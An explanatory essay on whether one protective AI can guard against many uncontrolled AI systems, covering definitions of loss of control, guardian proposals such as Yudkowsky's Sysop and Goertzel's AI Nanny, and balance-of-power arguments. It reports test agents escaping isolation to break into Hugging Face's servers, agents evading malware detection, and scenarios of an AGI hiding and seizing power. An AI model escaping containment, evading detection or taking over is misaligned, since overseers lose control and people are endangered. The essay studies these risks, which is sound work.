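# Can one protective AI system guard against many uncontrolled ones?

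## The question and its terms

One proposal for protecting people from dangerous AI systems is to give the job to another AI system, called a *defender*. In a simple case, a thousand AI agents are at work on the internet. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task by itself. It runs code, sends messages and sometimes spends money. These agents belong to banks, hospitals, software firms and private people. Most do what their owners want, but a few dozen have nobody who would stop them if they did harm. Some of those got out of a company's test environment, some are copies of a model that anyone can download, and some work for criminals. The defender's task is to find these few dozen and stop them before people get hurt.

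No AI system has the task of protecting the whole internet from uncontrolled ones, but there are smaller examples of both the threat and the defense. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of its servers. Microsoft has since announced Guardian Agents, which monitor a business's other agents and restrict them as the risk changes. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, the argument for them is that agents act faster than any human overseer can.

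### Two claims, and what joins them

The case raises two claims that should be judged separately. The first is that a world with many uncontrolled AI systems needs a defender acting for human interests. The second is that such a defender would destroy the safety that comes from having many independent systems.

The argument for needing a defender starts from the idea that how dangerous an uncontrolled AI is depends on what opposes it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an online forum post, supposes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) that faces only humans. Such an AI could probably wait for the right moment, turn people against each other and secretly build better technology. If other strong AI systems oppose it, the outcome is much less clear, and the question becomes whether the good ones can win.

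The argument from independence resembles the one for separating powers in a constitution. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, also a forum post and by its own description a rough idea, describes several highly capable systems from different organisations, with different designs and training. They are about equally strong and audit one another. No single system can take a significant action without the agreement of others, and the others scrutinise any system that deviates, so nobody has to be certain that any particular system is safe. If a defender that outmatches all of them were added, they might still audit it, but they could no longer make it comply with their findings.

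Both claims can be true at once. Evidence that uncontrolled agents are dangerous supports having a defender, but it leaves open how the defender would affect the other checks. Those checks could be valuable and still not be strong enough without a defender.

The defender's strength connects the claims. To stop every other system, a defender must be able to beat the strongest uncontrolled one, along with its copies and any systems that work with it. A defender that strong would also be able to beat the well-behaved systems that people would turn to if it failed. There may then be no system able to stop the defender itself. Vermeer (2025) described a smaller version of this problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. One option he examined was sending a "hunter/killer" AI after a rogue one, and he warned that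 people might lose control of the hunter as well.

The "may" in that sentence matters because many weaker systems acting together might still stop a stronger one. Or a defender might have only protective powers, such as repairing vulnerable software, and little ability to attack.

### Uncontrolled, aligned, corrigible

An AI system is *uncontrolled* when no responsible person can reliably direct, correct or stop it. News reports usually call such systems "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that this anthropomorphism makes for good headlines but hides the real issues. "Uncontrolled" is the safer word because it describes a system's relationship to the people around it without assuming anything about its motives.

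Official definitions are similar to this one but differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A United Nations scientific panel used nearly the same test in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible.

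Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how strictly the term is defined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that significant loss-of-control events are under way. Under the stricter definition, an episode does not count if the developer can end it at tolerable cost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with a chatbot that gets round one of its restrictions at the mild end. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with the severe end and distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". This distinction matters in practice because a defender still has something to do while control can be regained.

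The word "responsible" also matters. A definition limited to systems outside *anyone's* control would exclude an agent that steals bank details for a gang, because the gang controls it, even though the gang's victims need protection from it.

Some losses of control involve no system for a defender to target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose their own influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. A war between a defender and its opponents could presumably cause that much disruption even if the defender won.

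An *aligned* system reliably pursues what the people it serves intend. Training does not guarantee alignment. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a rule that matched their intention only while the coin stayed there.

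A *corrigible* system accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge. A system can be aligned or corrigible without being both. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but a misaligned agent does limited damage if somebody can notice the fault and switch it off. If a system resists shutdown, its makers need to have gotten its goals right from the start. Corrigibility also doesn't make a system safe for everyone, since a stolen corrigible system accepts corrections from the thief.

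### Three ways to lose control

AI systems can become uncontrolled by escaping, by being released without limits, or by being used maliciously. A defence that works against one of these can be useless against another.

Escape means that a system gets beyond the limits its operator set. The Hugging Face break-in began this way. Furze (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI* that OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit software flaws. The company had relaxed some safeguards to see what the models could do and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet, but the isolation failed. The intruders were in Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The operator is normally an ally against escape. It has the logs, the model and, at first, the machines, so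 early detection and a working off-switch help a great deal. That advantage shrinks once copies run on somebody else's hardware.

Release without limits means that a developer publishes a model in a form that others can run and alter as they please. The usual case is an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone may download. CFG's *Beyond the binary* credits such models with driving research and widening access, but says that nobody can contain them after release, because users can retrain them to bypass the built-in safeguards. Since the copies cannot be shut down centrally or recalled, a defender would have to protect the likely targets or watch the computing hardware, and would have to tell a few harmful copies from a great many harmless ones.

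Malicious use means that a system does what its user wants and the user wants harm. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* relays a case from the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents in a Russian espionage operation automatically rebuilt their malware each time security software detected it. Making an AI better at following its user's intentions doesn't help here and could make things worse. But there is a person behind the system. Police can arrest that person, governments can threaten or impose sanctions, and a company that hosts the model can close the account.

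Real cases mix the three. Furze mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, which looks like both release and malicious use. Someone might also set a system loose on purpose, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI.

Exercises at RAND showed how much the origin of an attack matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive response, but if an uncontrolled AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock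 down networks. They judged that the United States could not do both. They found some measures worth taking whatever the origin, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

Four tabletop sessions show that a defender able to act within seconds might have to commit to a response before anyone knows what it is fighting, but they can't establish which response would work.

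### One power or many

A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (1998) was already using it in a November 1998 mailing-list message, but said he was still looking for a good definition. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order whose top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

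The concept is broader than it first sounds. A democratic world republic could be a singleton and so could a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. It may contain any number of independent people and groups with their own aims. It may also be almost invisible: Bostrom describes a machine that does no more than enforce a few background conditions, for example to guarantee security. This matters for a *guardian*, meaning a single defender with power over all other AI systems. A guardian that promised to do nothing except keep the peace could still be a singleton, because what counts is the power it has and not how often it uses it. (Microsoft's Guardian Agents are defenders in a small way, but they are not a guardian in this sense. They watch the agents of the businesses that install them.)

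Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. He summarized the main objection as "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. None of these remedies is available if a singleton goes bad, because there are no other states outside it.

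A *multipolar* world has several powerful actors, none able to dominate the rest. In a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge the multipolar outcome safer for humanity, though they grant that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems. A world with a thousand AI agents is not multipolar if one agent controls the rest. A *defender network* is meant to provide protection while keeping power divided among several defenders, which are under separate control, share the task, and can act against one another.

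### How defences fail

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing it, given similar resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain it with software flaws. To put numbers on their example, suppose a program has a hundred flaws, all equally easy to find. If the attacker finds one and the defender finds and repairs one, the repair blocks the attack only if both found the same flaw, which happens one time in a hundred. If the defender repairs 95, an attacker who knows one flaw, picked at random, fails 95 times in a hundred, but an attacker who knows ten still gets in about four times in ten. The defender gains the advantage only when the repairs are complete or nearly so, which is why the balance can favour attackers at low levels of effort and defenders at high ones.

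The balance between attack and defence may be different in biology or physical infrastructure than in software. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points to two handicaps that defenders face across fields. A defending AI has to stay within the law, unlike an attacking one, and an attacker who wins decisively in any one field may bring down the defence in all the others.

A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. A guardian AI with no backup is one. Adding more defenders removes that weakness only if they fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, several safeguards fail together for one shared reason, such as a blind spot in the model they are all built on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same underlying model, or using the same tools, may fail together, though it found little evidence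 so far from systems in use. Another worry is *collusion*, in which AI systems cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another.

### What a judge of a proposal has to ask

Anyone judging a proposal for a defender can ask the questions in this order. If the answer to the first is no, the rest hardly matter.

1. Is a defender needed? Ordinary security, the law and owners who can switch off their own systems may be enough against some threats and hopeless against others.
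2. What would a single guardian over all other AI systems look like? Designs differ a good deal in how much power they hand over.
3. Could several defenders do the job instead, or defences that need no guardian at all?
4. How strong must the defence be? It might have to beat the strongest opponent, or all of them together, and it might have to start late.
5. What have tests and real incidents shown about AI systems in the defending role?
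6. Does the defender weaken the safety of having many systems, and by how much? The arithmetic turns on how likely any one system is to be aligned and on whether the systems fail independently.
7. Who commands the defender, and what limits it? If its commanders can shut it down, an attacker who impersonates them may be able to do so too. If nobody can, the people it protects have no remedy when it goes wrong.

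## Is a defender needed?

Those who think a defender is unnecessary expect AI systems to keep one another in check, much as states, firms and people do now. If they are right, nobody has to build a system strong enough to threaten all the others.

### Safety in numbers

The writer Ramez Naam contrasts two futures that people have proposed as safe. In the first, a single ultra-powerful AI protects everyone, provided that its builders were trustworthy, built it before anyone else and made no serious mistake. In the second, which he calls plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and people and their systems check each other.

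Naam prefers the plural future because, historically, plural societies have been resilient and have done the most for freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future too, but he thinks anyone who wants to give it up should have to produce "extremely strong evidence (not just hypotheticals)".

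Naam's history is about human societies and may not carry over to AI. Human rulers needed other people to farm, fight and pay taxes, whereas an AI system may not need people for anything. Plural societies also had police forces and armies, so they are examples of safety without one all-powerful defender, not of safety without any defenders. A reader replying to Naam asked him to picture a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

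In December 2015, OpenAI's founders made much the same bet as Naam. In an interview with Steven Levy, quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), Elon Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, especially if each one extended some individual's will. Levy asked whether this might also empower Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. According to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), this was why Musk wanted the company to be truly open, so that lots of people could build on its source code.

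Alexander, a blogger, thought the founders should have been worrying about a different doctor, Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good might still win if the best researchers join her and give her a head start. If she publishes her work, she loses that head start, because Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

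This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is a *hard takeoff*, a jump from weak to overwhelming AI that happens too fast for anyone else to catch up. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control, in which case neither good nor evil people can really "use" it. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Even then, he doubted that one company's lead would be so terrible, since governments break up monopolies and competitors catch up.

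Nothing like the cow example has happened in the ten years since, which helps the founders' side. Alexander's worry about control has held up better, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

OpenAI never fully tried its founders' plan to spread AI widely, so its history doesn't show whether the plan would have worked. On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after Alexander's essay, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, as Big Technology reports in *After Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduces the reasoning, which is close to Alexander's: if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. When Greenspun asked a friend at OpenAI whether he could download the source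 code, the friend laughed. Altman later said in an online question session, quoted by Willison (2025), that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing its models' weights, though not everyone at the company agreed.

### How far ahead the defence must be

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more careful version of the argument in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, using Kim Jong Un as an example of a badly misaligned agent. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and with them it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person, because other countries are so much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

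Barak measures intelligence in units of computing power, which is divided among attackers, defenders and neutral, profit-making work. Public order holds today because societies spend far more on policing, defence and other safety work than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI multiplies what each side gets for its resources. It may help attackers more, in which case defenders would need a bigger lead, but Barak sees no reason to think that the attackers' advantage is infinite. He also thinks very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources than small ones. In cases such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, he says, the defenders were the ones who could have used more intelligence.

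Barak argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, but he still thinks defenders are needed. They are one of his three categories, and he wants them to be far ahead. In a reply to a critic, he asked for a gap like the one between the United States and North Korea, and said that the nuclear ratio between the United States and Russia would not be enough. He also wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

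### Copying the opponent's strategy

Having more resources than an unaligned AI only helps people if they can use them as well as the AI uses its own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, named this condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then "steal" (copy) that strategy, as if she were playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

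Christiano starts from a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control 99%. He credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, and it goes like this:

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. Suppose that each group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI can.
3. There are now 100 equally placed players, so by symmetry each expects the same share of influence over the future.
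4. The shares add up to one. Each player expects 1%, and the human groups together expect 99%.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, can be used for whatever people later decide they want. People would presumably need aligned AI of about the same quality to carry out such strategies.

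The 99% is an average, and it can hide a serious risk. If the contest is winner-take-all, an expected 99% of the future means that people have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

People may also care less about the distant future than the AI does. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, since the resources people spend on the present leave the contest, which otherwise goes on as before. The size of the loss depends on the share people start with. If they hold 99% of the resources and spend half of theirs on the present, they still have about 98% of what remains in the contest, but if they start with 60%, their share falls to 43%.

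In the discussion under his post, Christiano added another failure that he said probably belonged in the original: people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would be much worse than opting out. If people waste 30 of their 99 units, they still hold 69 of the remaining 70, but if they give those 30 to the AI, they hold only 69 of 100. Even if researchers understood alignment, he expected that plenty of people might not bother with it.

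Wei Dai, another participant, objected that people may be unable to copy the AI. He argued that a corrigible system will do worse than one that is free to optimise, because it respects its user's wishes even when they are mistaken. The user may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy, let alone order an AI to copy it. Christiano replied that the user would give a broad instruction, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and let the AI choose the methods. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier descriptions of corrigible AI involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano said those descriptions covered one step in training, and that the system people deployed would learn from an even smarter AI. They never settled the disagreement, and another reader identified six possible meanings of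 "short-term preferences".

Dai's objection matters for any AI meant to protect people. An AI that waits for its users to understand and approve each move will be slower than an opponent with no users to ask, but people have to trust it much more if it doesn't wait. Dai also argued something close to the case for a guardian: if strategy-stealing turns out to be too hard, people would do better to seek an advantage big enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get governments to do it together.

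Another gap in Taylor's argument is that some strategies aren't worth copying. The argument is about games in which players divide a fixed total. If an unaligned AI releases a deadly virus, releasing another wouldn't save anybody, and the AI can't get ill. Copying protects people's share of resources, but to protect their bodies they need vaccines, filters and a way to detect the attack early.

### Who acts for people

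Two AI systems can limit each other's power while disregarding humans. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, until there was no Polish state left. Two AI systems that wanted land and electricity could reach a similar settlement, and their rivalry would not protect the people living there.

Altman skipped this problem in his answer to Levy. He started from the fact that most humans are good, but that applies to AI only if each system does what its human wants. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* doubted that good AIs would keep bad ones in check, because AIs would vary much less than humans do. The most powerful system can copy itself, and if developers fail to align their systems, they may all fail for the same reason. Another commenter replied that systems from different firms would still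 have different values. That's probably true, but those values could all be bad for people.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that even a small minority of aligned systems would be valuable. They imagine that each new *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, in their usage one that plans strategically and seeks power) has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives, about 10% of it will be aligned. They judge that humanity is more likely to survive in the second case, because it is sure to have some advocates.

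The comparison works only if each system turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others, and even then it's not obvious that 10% is enough. By Barak's standard, the aligned systems would be on the North Korean side of the ratio, so they would need allies among systems that don't care about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest something like this, since small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states have territory, trade or votes to offer. Aligned systems with a tenth of the world's computing power might have something to bargain with, but humans without them might have very little.

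### Whether the balance would last

Even a good balance protects people only for as long as it exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that several powerful systems would survive, and they start from a simple model with one attacker and one defender. The first AGI wants to disempower every possible rival before a rival can stop it. Whether it succeeds depends on three lengths of time:

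- the *attack time*, which the first AGI needs to plan and carry out its attack;
- the *defence time*, which the second AGI needs to plan and set up a defence;
- the *lag*, which is how far the second AGI's development runs behind the first's.

The attacker wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. Development time does not affect the outcome, because in the model it is the same for both AGIs.

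Suppose an attack takes 6 days, a defence takes 3, and the second AGI is 60 days behind. The attack is over long before the second AGI is ready to act. Now suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence still takes 3, and the lag is 15. The defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack would finish. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let numbers like these vary a little around their averages, the probability that a single power emerges is almost 1 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second.

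Someone who only has a view about which times are longer can also get a rough answer from the model. The table's example is a person who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack.

| Longest to shortest | Result in the model | Example probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag, attack, defence | One power | 70% |
| Lag, defence, attack | One power | 20% |
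| Defence, attack, lag | One power | 1% |
| Defence, lag, attack | One power | 1% |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 4% |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 4% |

This person should put the chance of a single power at 92% or more. The percentages only illustrate the method, and different beliefs would give a much lower figure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do argue provisionally that defending will take longer than attacking and that the lag will be long. Their argument rests partly on cybersecurity, where the attacker tends to have the advantage when both sides invest little. But more AGI projects would shorten the lag.

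Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with many powers, but their simplest model suggests that it might not last. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a balance of power to make a defender unnecessary. However, the model assumes that the first AGI wants to attack everyone and that a successful attack disempowers the victim permanently. It also leaves out defences set up in advance. The second AGI can't defend itself until it has finished developing, but people and weaker AI systems could have patched software and monitored data centres long before then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it an open question whether people could find and disable a dangerous AGI this way.

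### When every system obeys

Seth Herd thinks disaster could follow even if alignment works and every powerful AI does what its owner wants. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argues that the people in charge of AI projects will probably build AGIs that follow orders, because these people like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and because such AGIs look easier to build than ones with good values.

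The first group to have an AGI could use it to stop anyone else from building one (a *pivotal act*). Herd originally doubted that they would. If AI improves fairly slowly, early AGIs would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then watch for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war. So more and more people would own an AGI that can improve itself, and eventually somebody would tell theirs to hide, build robot factories, make itself smarter and take over.

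Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each player does better by attacking, and there is no later round in which to punish an attacker. He thinks the worst people are likely to attack first, because better people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

One reader replied that Herd's claims were inconsistent. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because the first attack *is* the pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, even a successful attacker can't stop others from building a new AI and displacing it. Herd agreed that an attack and a pivotal act take the same capabilities, but said that a feasible act can still be bloody and dangerous, so decent owners may put it off until somebody worse goes ahead. After more discussion he partly changed his mind, and he now expects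 the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act early, even if it is risky.

The scenario is much more convincing if the attacker can hide. In a similar argument that Herd cites, Eli Tyre says the decisive weapon must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because attackers will look for such weapons. But a self-improving AI needs chips and electricity, and a robot factory needs materials and a site. If others can spot these in time, the attacker loses surprise. Herd answers that the attacker can go underground, or as far from Earth as necessary. That seems much harder for the first such system than for a later one.

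Herd also lists some ways out. The world has so far survived a nuclear standoff among only nine participants, and he thinks a handful of superintelligences under a few governments could survive for a while in the same way. A coalition of cooperating AGIs could watch everyone, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. He most hopes that the first people to control an AGI will declare a global moratorium, promise to share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce it. The coalition and the AGI enforcing the moratorium would both be defenders.

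Preparing a pivotal act could provoke a first strike. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that many rival powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If one of them believed that somebody was about to take over the world, it might attack first. The essay also grants that a world of many AGIs would carry a constant risk of one attempting a takeover, so the fear of a first strike exists with or without a guardian.

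### When one person is enough

A balance of power mostly works through deterrence. North Korea's leaders hold back because they want to survive. Some people don't care whether they survive. If one of them could destroy a civilisation alone, having many peaceful systems would help only if those systems could stop the attack.

Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably watch and stop individuals or small groups, and there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The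 physicist Michael Nielsen discusses the hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023).

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody could have known beforehand that it had to be so expensive. Nielsen adds that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000 if bought as electricity at wholesale prices. The weapons designer Ted Taylor thought that a crude bomb would be quite simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. People are protected because plutonium is hard to make and under international control.

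Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there. Its inhabitants could build an advanced civilisation without suspecting any danger, until they learned enough chemistry to realise that a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He calls the rough opposite, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up, the "Friendly World Hypothesis".

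Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis. As long as aligned superintelligences dominate unaligned ones, he expects the aligned ones to discover any dangerous technology first, which would leave time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underrated governments, which mobilised quickly and enforced harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

One of his critics wasn't reassured, because if superintelligence compresses a century of progress into five years, many lethal technologies will arrive close together, and defenders will have to deal with every one. If there are ten, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they stop all ten only about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance each, they stop all ten about 90% of the time. The critic also pointed out that a defence can be possible in principle and still come too late. For example, people could in theory deflect an asteroid,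 but nobody could have done it in 1825.

This critic says that optimists carry a heavy burden of proof, while Naam puts the burden on pessimists. Neither can meet that burden yet, because nobody knows which technologies are coming or how hard they will be to defend against. Discovering a technology first helps only if a defence against it exists, so Barak's reply is weakest for technologies that have none.

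Even if Bostrom is right, people may not need an AI with power over all others. His hypothesis implies a need for better policing or better global governance. An AI could do some of the policing, but controlling a rare ingredient, such as plutonium, can prevent misuse without a guardian. Bostrom also recommends *differential technological development*, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Nielsen supports this but points out that markets undersupply safety, since everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not. The protective work would therefore need other funding, such as a tax on AI companies for the harms they cause.

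### Willing, able and permitted

Before adding a new defender, it makes sense to check which existing systems would be willing, able and permitted to protect people.

A system counts as *willing* only if protecting other people is part of its job, so being aligned is not enough. A bank's aligned agent does what the bank wants, which may include protecting the bank's customers but probably not the hospital next door. Herd's obedient AGIs are all aligned with their owners, and some would attack on command.

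*Able* means the defender can notice an attack and do something useful before the damage is done. It needs enough computing power and access to the right places. A system that is excellent at repairing software may be useless against a biological virus that has already spread through a city.

*Permitted* means that the defender's operator and the law allow it to act. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server to delete a dangerous program may be committing the same crime as the program's owner.

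Take a population of a thousand agents, 40 of them uncontrolled. The other 960 outnumber them 24 to 1, which looks like a comfortable lead. But suppose that only 50 of the 960 do security work, and that only 10 of those 50 may act outside their owner's own network. Then outside those networks it is 10 against 40. (Barak would count computing power rather than heads, but the correction is the same, because most well-behaved systems belong in his neutral category.)

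The remedy depends on whether permission, ability or willingness is missing. If existing systems lack permission, a change in the law or an agreement between companies may do more good than a new AI. If they lack ability, they need more computing power, better monitoring or protection outside software. If too few are willing because nobody wants to pay for protecting strangers, governments can pay for it. But if too few are willing because developers can't reliably align AI, a defender built with the same methods may be unwilling too.

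## One guardian over all other AI systems

If existing AI systems can't or won't protect people, somebody could build one new system with power over all the rest. Writers on AI have proposed such guardians for at least 25 years. The proposals range from a guardian that would run the solar system to one that would only stop other AI systems from growing too strong. Even a limited job can take a lot of power, because the guardian has to detect and stop whatever it is meant to prevent, anywhere in the world.

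### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) thought the first AI to become much smarter than people would probably choose to become a guardian, if it was "Friendly" (his word for reliably benevolent). This guardian, which he called a *Sysop*, short for system operator, would be "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", and later for everywhere else people settled.

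An ordinary operating system lets a program use its own memory freely but blocks it from overwriting another program's. The Sysop would apply the same rule to matter. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything with the mass he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome.

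The Sysop would still have to be everywhere. If some people chose to stay on Earth as biological humans, he expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence there too, in case somebody tried to absorb the other inhabitants or used a home computer to build an AI they could torment.

Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by considering what would happen without one. He used the setting of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become software and live in independent communities called polises. Suppose that every new superintelligence founds a polis with its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, then even if most of the new AIs are good, an aggressor will eventually appear and consume everyone without strong enough defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence is easier than attack, the rulers of an evil polis can create and torture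 trillions of victims, and nobody outside can break in to stop them.

So better shields would not make the Sysop unnecessary, because they would protect torturers too. The card argument also assumes that a single bad AI is enough to ruin things for nearly everybody. Suppose each new AI has an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor. The chance of at least one aggressor is 63% among 100 AIs and 95% among 300. If one aggressor is enough, it is always safer to draw a single card and then stop the game, as a Sysop would. But if the good AIs can contain an aggressor, as Barak expects, most of that advantage disappears, while the first card may still be a bad one.

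The Sysop has no end date. Yudkowsky thought people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that there was no good reason to fear the same from minds in general. He said his conclusion held only if this was true. He also left the decision to the AI. If no single entity deserved that much trust, or if relying on just one was unsafe, he thought a Friendly AI would work this out and set up many independent civilisations instead.

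Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, relay an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that weakens the point about human nature. Extra resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a system may seek power without having any instinct to dominate. Letting the AI decide whether it should have power doesn't solve this, since the system making the decision would be the one that wanted the power.

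Yudkowsky has reversed his advice. In 2001 he thought a ban on AI was hopeless, and that anyone who claimed they could stop the growth of computing should first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case. By 2025 he was urging a global ban on superintelligence, as *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts. That post also describes, from memory, a presentation of the Sysop proposal at a conference around 2001. Yudkowsky's recent book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "anyone" presumably includes people who want to build a guardian.

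### A nanny with a retirement date

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a guardian that would eventually leave. He thought nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly superintelligence, and he wanted time to work it out before the *Singularity*, the point at which AI far beyond human level changes the world in ways that people can't predict. The *AI Nanny* would hold things together until then. He listed what it would need:

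- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars
- an explicit set of goals, and a way of choosing whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them
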